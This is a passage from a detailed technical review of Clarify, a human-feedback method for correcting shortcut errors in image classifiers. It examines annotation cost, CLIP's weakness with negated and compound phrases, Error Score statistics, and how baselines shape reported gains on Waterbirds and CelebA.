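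Some failures are easier to recognise than to describe. For these, an annotator could look at individual mistakes and say whether each one belongs to the same pattern. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, using online comments that a language model had to classify as toxic or not. Their slices, or groups of related comments, included comments about women or Christians and comments that provoked reactions such as "disagree" or "sad".

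The annotator first marks a few comments as inside or outside a slice. The program trains a small classifier to predict membership from the language model's internal representation of each comment. The annotator then labels the comment on which this classifier is least certain, the program adds that label to its training data, and the process repeats. On the "disagree" slice, the best version predicted membership with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, 2% of the 12,504 available. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels and needed little or no tuning. Across several slices, choosing comments this way gave competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available labels.

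The effort depended heavily on the slice. A few hundred answers were enough for slices with distinctive vocabulary, such as those about women or Christians, while some of the reaction slices barely improved with fewer than 1,000. Even at 1.6 seconds each, 250 answers would take nearly 7 minutes, and reading a comment probably takes longer than glancing at a picture. Writing a phrase is clearly quicker when the feature has a simple name and CLIP recognises it.

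Membership answers could be worth the extra time when CLIP doesn't recognise the feature. A person who spots a hospital's metal marker on X-rays can point to more examples of it, and a program might learn to detect the marker from those examples without a useful text embedding. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. They worked with text, used slices that people had already defined, and identified members but didn't retrain the toxicity classifier to see whether it improved.

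*Interactive Weak Supervision* tested a compromise in which a program proposes a cluster of similar images and a person judges whether belonging to the cluster predicts a class. Participants saw about 8 images from the cluster on average, plus 15 from a wider set around it, and answered in 8.8 seconds, only about twice as long as it took to label one image. At that rate, an annotator could judge 18 clusters in 2.7 minutes. However, the method needed about 100 judgements to work well, and the study aimed to label a new dataset.

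A program that chooses which questions to ask the annotator can miss the classifier's confident mistakes. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, studied the common practice of requesting class labels for the images on which a classifier is least certain. A classifier that relies on backgrounds can be confident that a waterbird in a forest is a landbird, so the program never requests a label for the image that would expose the error. They instead average the uncertainty over all images from each source, such as a camera or a region, and request labels from the most uncertain sources. Clarify avoids the problem because every image on its page already has a class label, so confident mistakes appear among the errors too.

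### What the 2.7 minutes leave out

Someone has to supply those class labels, and the validation set must contain enough errors to show a pattern. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land. A classifier that gets 60% of them right, as in the early Group DRO experiments, makes about 53 errors. If the 1,199 validation images had the same proportions as the training set, only 14 would show waterbirds on land, and the classifier would make about 6 errors on them. Getting 50 errors would then require labelling about 10,700 images, which would take nearly 8 hours at the speed people managed on MNIST. Most projects already hold back some labelled images, and 6 errors may be enough to suggest "forest". However, the easy conditions in the study probably helped its participants.

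The computing adds less work. The developers must first train a classifier, but DFR and Just Train Twice require this too. The developers must also compute the CLIP embeddings and put the page on a server. Retraining is quick if they save the network's features. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) reports that retraining a last layer this way takes less than a minute on standard hardware.

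The annotator's time grows with the number of classes. At the study's pace, describing both Waterbirds classes would take 5.4 minutes, and describing all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, would take 45 hours. Lee and colleagues first used a program to pick 100 promising ImageNet classes, which would still take 4.5 hours to describe. Annotators also need training. Chang and colleagues spent 5 to 10 minutes on instructions and practice for a simpler task, so training could easily take longer than the annotation session itself.

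One annotator may also not be enough, because some participants struggled. The best single result in the study took about 70 minutes of human time per dataset, which is the total for all 26 sessions.

Checking the repair may take the most time. For each participant, Lee and colleagues report the phrase that led to the highest worst-group accuracy. They could identify it only by retraining with the different phrases and testing each classifier on images with group labels, which Clarify's intended users don't have. A team would need roughly 100 pictures of waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them to within about 8 percentage points. If 5% of its waterbird pictures were taken on land, it would have to look through 2,000 of them, which takes 53 minutes at 1.6 seconds each. Looking only at the pictures that CLIP matches to "forest" would be much faster, but it would leave out the ones CLIP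 missed, which the repair probably helped least.

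## What makes a phrase good, and can annotators tell?

A phrase must meet three requirements to repair a classifier. It must name a feature that predicts the classifier's mistakes. CLIP must recognise that feature from the annotator's words. Giving equal weight to images with and without the feature must also help the group on which the classifier does worst. The Error Score tests the first two requirements together, but nothing on Clarify's page tests the third.

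### What the participants typed

Lee and colleagues published every phrase from their user study. For each participant, they also identified the phrase with the highest Error Score and the phrase that led to the highest worst-group accuracy after retraining. The table shows how often some of these phrases ranked first.

| Dataset | Phrase | Times it had a participant's highest Error Score | Times it gave a participant's highest worst-group accuracy |
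|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | "forest" or "forests" | 6 | 6 |
| Waterbirds | "trees" | 4 | 1 |
| Waterbirds | "water" | 3 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | "birds" | 1 | 0 |
| Waterbirds | "no water" | 0 | 1 |
| Waterbirds | "been generated by ai" | 0 | 0 |
| CelebA | "men" | 8 | 2 |
| CelebA | Darker blond hair, in four wordings | 4 | 0 |
| CelebA | "glasses" | 0 | 1 |

These comparisons cover only the few phrases each participant tried, so a participant's best phrase may still be poor. That probably explains why "red" produced one participant's best Waterbirds classifier.

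"Forest" meets all three requirements. Most of the misclassified waterbirds are in forests, CLIP can recognize forests, and balancing on forests raises the weight of the rarest group. For every annotator who typed "forest", it was their best phrase by at least one of the two measures.

"Birds" fails the first requirement because every picture in the dataset shows a bird. It still had the highest Error Score for one participant, because some pictures always resemble a word more than others do. "Been generated by ai" was a perceptive guess because the Waterbirds pictures are composites, but the pictures the classifier gets right are composites too. Lee and colleagues say that other participants described the class itself or wrote something as general as "the model is wrong".

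"No water" is an accurate description of the errors, but it fails the second requirement because CLIP mostly ignores the word "no".

The phrases about darker blond hair show how the third requirement can fail. The classifier often misclassifies people with dark blond hair, and for four participants a phrase such as "darker blonde" had the highest Error Score, but no participant got their best worst-group accuracy from one of these phrases. The worst group in CelebA is blond men, and balancing dark against light blond hair does little to improve accuracy on that group. A team that cared about dark-blond people might be happy with the result, but the benchmark has no group that would show the improvement.

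Some phrases are too vague to judge. In a portrait, "light colors" could mean the hair, the clothes or the backdrop, and CLIP's similarity score doesn't show which of these it reflects. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates how many readings a description has and asks the user a clarifying question when there are too many. It works on collections of text, where a user might want to find "original" essays. Clarify could ask similar questions about images, but each one would take more of the annotator's time.

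### Why "no", "and" and "or" are hard for CLIP

Around ten of the published phrases contain a negation, such as "not blond" or "people not facing the camera". Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, tested how negation affects CLIP's similarities. They ranked everyday photographs from the COCO dataset by similarity to a phrase such as "a dog", then by similarity to "no dog". Across many kinds of object, the two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. When they compared a photograph that contained the object with one that did not, the "no" phrase was more similar to the photograph without the object only 11.2% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

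An annotator who types "no water" therefore gets roughly the same matches as for "water". Suppose a class has 25 errors, mostly in forests, and 25 correct predictions, mostly on water. If "forest" matches 22 of the errors and 3 of the correct predictions, it scores 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. At the mirror-image cut-off, "no water" would match 3 errors and 22 correct predictions, a gap of −0.76. The phrase "no water" scores near zero even though the annotator has named the right feature.

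This needn't matter if the threshold separates the water scenes from the land scenes, because retraining treats the two slices alike. But Clarify automatically picks the threshold that maximises TPR − FPR, and for "water" that is likely to be an extreme value at which almost every image matches or almost none does. One slice then contains only a handful of images, and slice-balanced weighting gives them half the class's weight. Clarify could avoid this by scoring the gap in either direction, so that a phrase describing the correct predictions would count as much as one describing the errors. Until it does, annotators should name what is in the misclassified pictures, not what is missing.

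Compound phrases have a related problem. Alshehri and colleagues found that CLIP's similarity to "A and B" behaves much like the average of its similarities to A and to B, which can be high when only one of the two is present. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.32 to "tall trees" and 0.16 to "dark background" averages 0.24, so it ranks above an image with 0.23 for both, even though the second image fits the whole phrase better. In their tests, images containing both objects had the highest average similarity for only 60% of the "A and B" phrases. Replacing "and" with "or" changed the ranking about as little as a trivial rewording did.

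To find out why, they split each phrase's embedding into two parts. One part is a nearly equal mixture of the two nouns' embeddings, and it largely determines the ranking. The remainder carries the effect of words such as "no" and "or". For "no A", the remainder tends to point in the right direction but is too weak to change the ranking. Making it much stronger raised the share of correct comparisons from 12% to about 66%. For "neither A nor B", the remainder points the wrong way, so strengthening it doesn't help.

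Averaging is harmless, and may help, when both parts of a phrase indicate the same feature. "Dark backgrounds and tall trees" appears in both lists of best phrases, probably because each half is an imperfect clue to a forest and two clues are more reliable than one. A compound phrase is riskier when the classifier fails only on images that combine two features. For example, it might fail on men with long hair but not on other men or on women with long hair.

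### Have newer image-text models fixed this?

Models like CLIP have improved at handling "and" and "or" but hardly at all at handling "no". Alshehri and colleagues compared CLIP with SigLIP 2, a similar model from 2025. Each question had an image and two captions, one true and one false, so guessing would give 50%. The last two columns show results for their own method, which scores each feature separately and then combines the scores.

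| Caption type | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | CLIP, features scored separately | SigLIP 2, features scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No A | 58.0% | 59.7% | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| Neither A nor B | 54.4% | 55.2% | 82.4% | 88.8% |
| A but not B | 66.0% | 68.8% | 82.8% | 86.4% |
| A and B | 68.7% | 76.7% | 84.7% | 89.3% |
| A or B | 42.0% | 74.0% | 90.7% | 98.7% |

CLIP's 58.0% on "no A" is only about 8 points above what a model would get by always preferring the caption without "no", since the true caption contained a negation only about half the time. The ranking test, where CLIP got 11.2%, is closer to what Clarify does, because Clarify compares many images with one phrase.

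Alshehri and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP than Clarify does, but larger models don't seem to handle negation better. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the right caption for an image from four. On one dataset, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption listed what was present, and 3% when it listed what was absent. Models with 632 million parameters did no better overall than models with 86 million, and neither did two newer designs, SigLIP and AIMV2. *HANCLIP* (2026) also found many modern models close to chance on negation.

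The likely cause is the training data, because people rarely caption a photograph with what isn't in it. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that such captions often don't match their images. Retraining CLIP on more negated captions has had mixed results. Alhamoud and colleagues considerably raised accuracy on their multiple-choice questions this way, but the best of five retrained versions of CLIP reached only 19.0% on Alshehri and colleagues' ranking test. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead steers CLIP's embeddings along a "negation" direction that already exists in them, without retraining.

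Scoring the features separately seems the most practical fix for a system like Clarify because it leaves CLIP unchanged. A language model splits the phrase into features. CLIP estimates the probability p that each is present, and the program uses 1 − p for a feature that should be absent. For "and" it leans toward the lowest of these values, and for "or" toward the highest. Setting the scale for the probabilities takes as few as 50 labelled images. The method still depends on CLIP recognising each feature. Accuracy was 90.4% when CLIP detected every object in the phrase well, and 76.0% when it detected at least one of them poorly. Alshehri and colleagues tested the method only on objects, so its performance on backgrounds or hair colours is unknown.

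### The best score and the best classifier often come from different phrases

The phrase with a participant's highest Error Score often did not give their best classifier, which suggests that the score is not a reliable guide. The two phrases differed for at least 9 of the 26 participants on Waterbirds and at least 14 of the 26 on CelebA. These are lower limits because Lee and colleagues' table groups the phrases by dataset instead of by participant. They come from comparing the list of highest-scoring phrases with the list of phrases that gave the best classifiers. A participant whose two phrases were the same must have contributed that phrase to both lists.

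The clearest case is "men", which describes the known shortcut in CelebA almost perfectly and had the highest Error Score for eight participants. Yet at least six of them got higher worst-group accuracy with another phrase. The CelebA phrases that produced participants' best classifiers include "women", "buns", "smiles", "pink" and "white backgrounds".

"Women" makes sense, since it splits the class much as "men" does, with the sides swapped. The others are harder to explain. The choice of phrase may matter less on CelebA because much of the improvement comes from giving the small blond class more weight, which added about 30 points in the experiments by Stromberg and colleagues. Almost any phrase could then produce a decent classifier, and small differences between retrained classifiers would decide which phrase came first. Consistent with this explanation, the participants' best worst-group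 accuracies varied less on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, than on Waterbirds, where it was 9.0.

A team without group labels has to choose a phrase by its Error Score, as Clarify does. The user study's published averages instead use each participant's best-performing phrase, so they are higher than Clarify's own rule would have achieved. Lee and colleagues don't say by how much.

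A team could instead retrain with each plausible phrase and test every resulting classifier on the slices defined by all of the phrases, using images the annotators haven't seen. It would then keep the classifier with the highest accuracy on its worst slice. This method needs no group labels and would penalise a repair that helped dark-blond people but neglected men, provided somebody had typed "men". Nobody seems to have tested whether it picks better phrases than the Error Score.

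### How much of an Error Score is luck?

Because the threshold is chosen automatically, even a meaningless phrase usually gets an Error Score above zero. Suppose a class has 25 errors and 25 correct predictions, and the phrase is unrelated to either. As the threshold drops past the images one at a time, from most to least similar to the phrase, each error raises TPR − FPR by 1/25 and each correct prediction lowers it by 1/25. The difference starts and ends at zero, and the Error Score is the highest value it reaches, which is exactly zero only about once in 26 times.

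Statisticians call this highest point the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For n errors and m correct predictions, the probability that a meaningless phrase scores above d is approximately

$$P(\text{score} > d) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{2nm}{n+m}\, d^2\right)$$

and its average score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\pi (n+m)}{2nm}}$$

By this reference's calculation, a meaningless phrase scores about 0.18 on average with 25 errors and 25 correct predictions. An annotator who tries ten independent meaningless phrases and keeps the best can expect about 0.33. The exact values are slightly lower, at 0.16 and 0.31, assuming that no two images are equally similar to the phrase. To be reasonably sure that a score isn't luck, an annotator would want more than about 0.35 for a single phrase or 0.46 for the best of ten, using the usual 5% level.

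Larger validation sets reduce the problem. The Waterbirds validation set has 266 waterbirds. If a classifier got 53 of them wrong, a meaningless phrase would score about 0.10 on average, and the best of ten would average about 0.18. ImageNet is closer to the first example because it has only 50 validation images per class. Lee and colleagues shortlisted ImageNet classes with a program that suggested up to 50 keywords per class and ranked the classes by their highest keyword Error Score. In a class with 25 errors, the best of 50 independent meaningless keywords would average about 0.42. Some classes probably made the shortlist by luck, but this mainly wastes the annotator's time, because a person still has to find a convincing phrase.

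Real phrases are not independent. "Trees", "forest" and "woods" match many of the same images, so trying all three gives fewer chances of a high score by luck than the formula assumes. On the other hand, the formula doesn't account for annotators looking at the errors before they type anything. If four of the misclassified birds happen to have their wings spread, that coincidence will make "wings" both seem like a good idea and score well.

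The remedy is to check the phrase on images that weren't used to choose it. Before the session, the developers set aside half of each class's validation images and hide them from the annotator. The annotator chooses a phrase using the other half, and the program sets the threshold on that same half. The program then calculates TPR − FPR on the hidden half, keeping the phrase and threshold fixed. A meaningless phrase will average zero on this test, however many others the annotator tried first.

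The check is imprecise with so few images. Half of a 50-image class contains 12 or 13 errors and as many correct predictions, so the standard error of the gap can be as large as 0.2, and the check can detect only strong phrases. For the 266 waterbirds, the standard error would be about 0.11. The check also covers only the first two requirements, so "darker blonde" could pass it easily and still not help the classifier with blond men.

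### How often do people describe failures correctly?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can meet the first requirement without feedback. They recruited 15 computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or worked in the field. The students had to describe the failures of a network that was trained to recognise objects in COCO photographs but sometimes missed airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli.

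Each student saw 12 sets of 20 images, with the network's errors outlined in red. For each set, they described one kind of image on which they thought the network did badly and marked the images that fitted. Some sets were random samples of errors. Two programs, PlaneSpot and Domino, made the others by clustering similar images on which the network often failed. Three students described each of the 60 sets, giving 180 descriptions.

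Johnson and colleagues then checked the descriptions on new images. For each description, they used CLIP to find candidates and picked by hand up to 40 that fitted. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a sample of the whole class. They found at least 15 fitting images for 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of those (51%) were correct.

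| How the images were chosen | Descriptions that were correct | Images in the set that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The students also found the programs' sets easier to describe.

A description that fitted more of the images was no more likely to be correct. For PlaneSpot and Domino sets, 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the programs tend to pick images the network got wrong. A set might show 20 giraffes standing near zebras, most of which the network missed. "Giraffes with zebras" would fit every image, but it would be incorrect because the network finds most giraffes near zebras elsewhere.

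The students often disagreed as well. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the PlaneSpot and Domino sets, and for 30% all three descriptions were different.

The 51% figure depends on how the researchers found images to check. With two other methods, 37% and 68% of descriptions were correct, although Domino always came first and random errors last. The results vary because CLIP tends to favour typical, easy examples, which also matters for Clarify. In a small trial with five descriptions, only 48% of the images that CLIP ranked highest fitted the description. This rose to 75% when the researchers ranked images by how much better they matched the full description than the class name alone. The network was right on 47% of the fitting images from the first method and 30% of those from the second. For Clarify, this suggests leaving the class name out of the phrase. Every image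 in the class already shows a waterbird, so "waterbird in a forest" may favour pictures with a prominent bird over pictures with a lot of forest.

The main lesson for Clarify is that people often describe some errors sensibly without identifying what causes errors, and that training in machine learning doesn't prevent this mistake. Annotators using Clarify will probably disagree too, so asking several people is a way to collect different candidate descriptions. Six of Clarify's 26 participants chose some form of "forest" for Waterbirds, but that dataset has one strong, deliberately planted shortcut. COCO's failures arose naturally and are likely to be more typical of what a development team would face.

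The error rate from Johnson's study doesn't carry over to Clarify, because the students in that study had one attempt and no feedback. Several said they would have liked to see the network's performance on more images, and one wanted to retrieve other images to "see how good my label was." Clarify's page offers roughly this. An annotator who typed "giraffes with zebras" would see correctly classified images move to the matching side and could try another phrase. It is unknown how many wrong descriptions this feedback prevents, because Lee and colleagues didn't test the phrases on new images as Johnson did. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so either.

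## How much do the worst groups gain on benchmarks with known shortcuts?

With phrases from the user study, Clarify reached an average worst-group accuracy of 69.8% on Waterbirds and 83.7% on CelebA. The size of the improvement depends heavily on which version of standard training Clarify is compared with.

The table gives Lee and colleagues' results with ResNet-50, the smaller of the two CLIP image networks they tested. In the zero-shot rows, CLIP classifies each picture without any training by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picking the closest. Group prompts also name the background or gender. Standard training comes in three versions. Uniform weighting counts every image equally, class-balanced weighting gives the two classes equal total weight, and worst-class training updates the classifier at each step on the class with the higher loss.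 Only DFR and Group DRO use group labels for training.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, class prompts | 36.6% | 92.2% | 74.0% | 81.9% |
| Zero-shot, group prompts | 55.9% | 87.8% | 70.8% | 82.6% |
| Standard training, uniform | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Standard training, class-balanced | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
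| Standard training, worst-class | 55.9% | 95.8% | 56.9% | 94.1% |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Clarify, a researcher's own phrases | 75.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% | 92.1% |
| DFR | 78.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

On both datasets, the average participant did better on the worst group than every method without group labels, but did worse than Group DRO by 11.5 points on Waterbirds and 5.5 on CelebA. The best participants roughly matched Group DRO. On Waterbirds, the best participant also scored almost 7 points higher than a researcher who had helped build the system. With 26 people each trying several phrases, some of the best participants' advantage is probably luck.

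### The gain depends on the baseline

The next table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy the average participant gained over each version of standard training.

| Compared with | Waterbirds | CelebA | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weighting | 6.4 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Class-balanced weighting | 21.2 | 17.9 | 19.6 |
| Worst-class training | 13.9 | 26.8 | 20.4 |

On CelebA, most of the 52.6-point gain comes from balancing the classes rather than from the phrase. Only 15% of the training images show blond people, so a classifier trained with uniform weights can do poorly on that whole class with little effect on its overall performance. Balancing the classes, which doesn't require looking at any mistakes, raises worst-group accuracy from 31.1% to 65.8%. That is about two thirds of the total gain, and the phrase accounts for the remaining 17.9 points.

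On Waterbirds, balancing the classes lowers worst-group accuracy from 63.4% to 48.6%. The group sizes may explain the drop. With uniform weights, waterbirds outnumber landbirds about 6 to 1 in training images with water backgrounds, and landbirds outnumber waterbirds 62 to 1 in those with land backgrounds. Balancing the classes changes both weighted ratios to about 19 to 1. This helps waterbirds on land, but it makes a water background much stronger evidence for a waterbird. Landbirds on water probably became the worst group, although the published results don't identify which group was worst.

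The fair baseline for Waterbirds therefore depends on how Clarify weights the two classes during retraining, which the paper does not specify. The phrase adds about 21 points if Clarify balances the classes and about 6 if it leaves them at their natural sizes.

Retraining with random words, using the same procedure and class weights, would show more clearly how much of the gain remains without meaningful descriptions. The Clarify experiments have no such control, but a later human-feedback method does. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a program generates altered versions of training images, and a teacher decides which ones to add to the training set. One of the teachers accepts or rejects images at random, to check that any improvement comes from the teacher's judgement and not just from more varied images. The equivalent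 control for Clarify would need only more runs of last-layer training.

Even standard training with uniform weights gives very different results in different papers, presumably because the training settings differ. Lee and colleagues also reprint figures from a 2022 paper by Michael Zhang and Christopher Ré, in which standard training on the same CLIP network reached only 7.9% on the worst Waterbirds group and 11.9% on the worst CelebA group. Measured from those baselines, the average participant gained 62 points on Waterbirds and 72 on CelebA. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still uses the low figures as the baseline in a comparison. Group DRO is a much steadier reference point. Jiang and colleagues measured 83.7% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA for their version of it, close to the 81.3% and 89.2% in the table above.

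### Where do the 17.1 and 7.3 points come from?

*Clarify*'s headline result is an average gain of 17.1 points in worst-group accuracy across the two datasets. *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, the 2023 workshop version, gives 7.3 points in its abstract. Neither figure comes with a stated baseline.

No single row of the results table yields the headline gain of 17.1 points. The three versions of standard training give mean gains of 29.5, 19.6 and 20.4 points, class prompts give 21.5, and group prompts give 13.4. The closest sensible match compares the best participant with the strongest method that uses no group labels, which is uniform weighting on Waterbirds and class prompts on CelebA. The gains are then 19.1 and 14.8 points, or 17.0 on average. The same comparison for the average participant gives 6.4 and 9.7, or about 8, near the workshop's 7.3. Both near-matches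 could be coincidences. If the first is not, the headline figure describes the best of 26 people on each dataset rather than a typical user.

The statistical tests appear to use the same baselines. Lee and colleagues ran an analysis of variance for each dataset, which compares the difference between two conditions with the spread of results within them. They report F(1, 24) = 12.96 for Waterbirds (p < 0.002) and 262.44 for CelebA (p < 0.001). If the baseline is a fixed number, F is the squared ratio of the gain to its standard error. The participants' standard deviations were 9.0 and 3.1 points, so gains of 6.4 and 9.7 would give F values of about 13 and 255. However, the 24 degrees of freedom don't fit this reading, because they imply 26 results across both conditions, and the participants alone would account for all of them.

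In follow-up Tukey tests, which correct for the number of comparisons, Clarify did better than every baseline tested on both datasets (p < 0.005). The CelebA result is hardly in doubt. On Waterbirds, the 95% confidence interval for the participants' mean runs from about 66% to 73%, so the gain over uniform weighting could be anywhere from 3 to 10 points. Individual results varied much more. If they followed a bell curve, about 6 of the 26 participants would have scored below uniform weighting, even with their best phrase.

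### What does the repair cost on ordinary pictures?

Uniform weighting gave an average accuracy of 96.0% on Waterbirds, and the average participant's phrase lowered it to 84.1%. These averages almost certainly weight each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 11% of the validation images, and the test set has a similar make-up. A classifier that got 36.6% of them wrong could average at most 95.9% on a set with that make-up, so the reported 96.0% is possible only if rare groups count for less.

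The repaired classifier therefore loses accuracy mainly on common pictures, such as landbirds in forests. In 1,000 new pictures with the same mix as the training set, the original classifier would make about 40 mistakes and the repaired one about 159. Only about 12 of the 1,000 pictures would show waterbirds on land, and the original classifier would get 4 or 5 of those wrong. The repair is not worthwhile for this mix of pictures, but it makes sense if the rare combinations will be more common in use than they were in training, or if mistakes on them do much more harm.

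Group labels reduce the drop in average accuracy but don't eliminate it. DFR lowers the average to 90.8% and Group DRO to 88.1%, and both are more accurate on the worst group than the average participant's classifier. A good phrase also limits the drop, since the best participant's classifier averaged 90.7%.

On CelebA, average accuracy falls slightly, from 95.4% to 93.2%. Balancing the classes already lowers it to 93.4%, so the phrase itself seems to cause almost none of the drop.

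### Choosing the phrase with the answers in hand

The row for the average participant has a more serious problem, because 69.8% and 83.7% are averages over each person's best-performing phrase, which Lee and colleagues picked using group labels. Someone using Clarify without such labels would have to choose a phrase by its Error Score, and Lee and colleagues don't report the resulting accuracy.

Picking the best of several results raises the average even when they differ only by chance. If a participant tried four phrases, and the resulting classifiers varied randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would beat a typical one by about 5 points. That would be most of the gain over uniform weighting on Waterbirds.

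The published phrase lists put some limits on how much following the Error Score could reduce the gains. On Waterbirds, the two rules picked different phrases for at least 9 of the 26 participants. If it was exactly 9, following the Error Score would have to lower their results by 18 points on average to cancel the 6.4-point gain. On CelebA, the full phrase lists share only 6 entries, so the rules disagreed for at least 20 participants. If it was exactly 20, their results would have to fall by about 23 points each to cancel the gain over class-balanced training. The CelebA improvement would therefore probably remain under the Error Score, though it might shrink. The Waterbirds improvement over uniform weighting is less secure, especially if the rules disagreed for many more than 9 people.

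This practice is common. Four of the correction methods that Jiang and colleagues compare train without group labels but use them for validation. But it matters more for Clarify, because the phrase is the only human contribution, and the selection step hides how often people would have chosen the wrong one.

A team could label a small validation sample by group and use it to pick the phrase, but small samples make this unreliable. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a version of Waterbirds whose validation set has roughly the same proportions as the training set and contains only 13 waterbirds on land. A single picture therefore changes the measured accuracy on that group by almost 8 points. In some of their experiments, Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in each rare group, and they blame this for erratic results from Group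 DRO and other methods.

With very little data, choosing settings by worst-group loss can hurt the worst group. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a paper on algorithms that must perform well on many groups at once, compares this method with choosing settings by total loss. With 26,000 training points per run, choosing by worst-group loss improved results for the worst group. With 260, it sometimes left that group with a higher loss than choosing by total loss did. The paper recommends aiming for the worst group only when there is enough validation data.

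Choosing the phrase by average validation accuracy would need no group labels, but it would require a validation set with many pictures for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Half the pictures in the usual Waterbirds validation set are of this kind, so a classifier that relies on the shortcut gets a poor average. In a set that resembled the training data, only 5% would be, and the average would depend much less on accuracy in the rare groups.

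### A stronger network leaves less to gain

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP network. They used only the researchers' own phrases, so there are no results for the participants' phrases. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, uniform | 79.5% | 97.4% | 25.7% | 94.6% |
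| Standard training, class-balanced | 71.1% | 97.2% | 63.7% | 92.6% |
| Standard training, worst-class | 74.3% | 97.1% | 56.9% | 93.3% |
| Clarify, researchers' phrases | 81.8% | 96.8% | 88.8% | 90.9% |
| DFR | 85.9% | 93.5% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Group DRO | 88.5% | 92.7% | 88.1% | 91.1% |

On CelebA, Clarify matches the methods that use group labels. It beats class-balanced training by 25 points, so the written description clearly helps there, even with a strong network.

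On Waterbirds, Clarify raises worst-group accuracy by only 2.3 points over uniform weighting. This may be partly because the larger network starts with much higher worst-group accuracy, but Group DRO gains 9.0 points from the same start. Clarify's average accuracy also changes little, falling by 0.6 points compared with 4.7 for Group DRO, so the reweighting seems to have barely changed this classifier. The slices might have been too impure, or the weights too weak to shift a layer that already fitted the training data well, but the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

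The people who wrote the phrases knew the shortcut and how the system worked, so the problem probably wasn't that they failed to notice forests. A team that already has a strong network and a dataset like Waterbirds should expect little improvement from Clarify as published, though there isn't much downside to trying it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026 on the same networks

No published work seems to replicate the user study, and no paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to use Clarify as a baseline. Jiang and colleagues tested seven correction methods on the same two CLIP networks and the same two datasets, but did not test Clarify.

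Their own method is the closest available check on what a short description can do. They give CLIP a pair of phrases for the known shortcut, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water", and assign every training image in both classes to the better match. This produces four estimated groups. Each image in group g then gets a weight

$$w_g \propto \frac{1}{N_g}\exp\left[\eta\,(1-\bar{p}_g)\right]$$

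where $N_g$ is the number of images in the group, $\bar{p}_g$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to their correct class, and η is a constant. A group gets more weight if it is small or if the classifier finds it hard. The program rescales the weights so that both classes have the same total, and updates them throughout training. With η set to zero, this is slice-balanced weighting applied to both classes at once.

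| Network and dataset | Clarify, researchers' phrases | Jiang and colleagues | Group DRO, as run by Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 75.7% | 81.2% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 89.1% | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 81.8% | 86.5% | 87.4% |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 88.8% | 88.4% | 88.9% |

On Waterbirds, Jiang and colleagues' method does about 5 points better than Clarify on the worst group and comes close to Group DRO, without group labels for training or validation. This suggests that words alone provide most of the information needed, and that Clarify's weak result with ViT-L/14 comes from how it uses the phrase. However, the two methods differ in more than their use of the phrase, since Jiang and colleagues adjust CLIP's class prompts instead of training a last layer. Their method also has lower average accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, at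 90.2% compared with 96.8% for Clarify. Because the researchers already knew the shortcut when they wrote the phrases, the experiment doesn't test whether anyone would have found it.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how accurately different methods label the incidental feature in the group where each method does worst. With ViT-L/14, naming the feature gave 72.0% accuracy on Waterbirds and 97.1% on CelebA. Treating each class's misclassified training images as its minority gave only 16.1% and 16.5%, probably because the trained classifier classifies most of the rare training images correctly.

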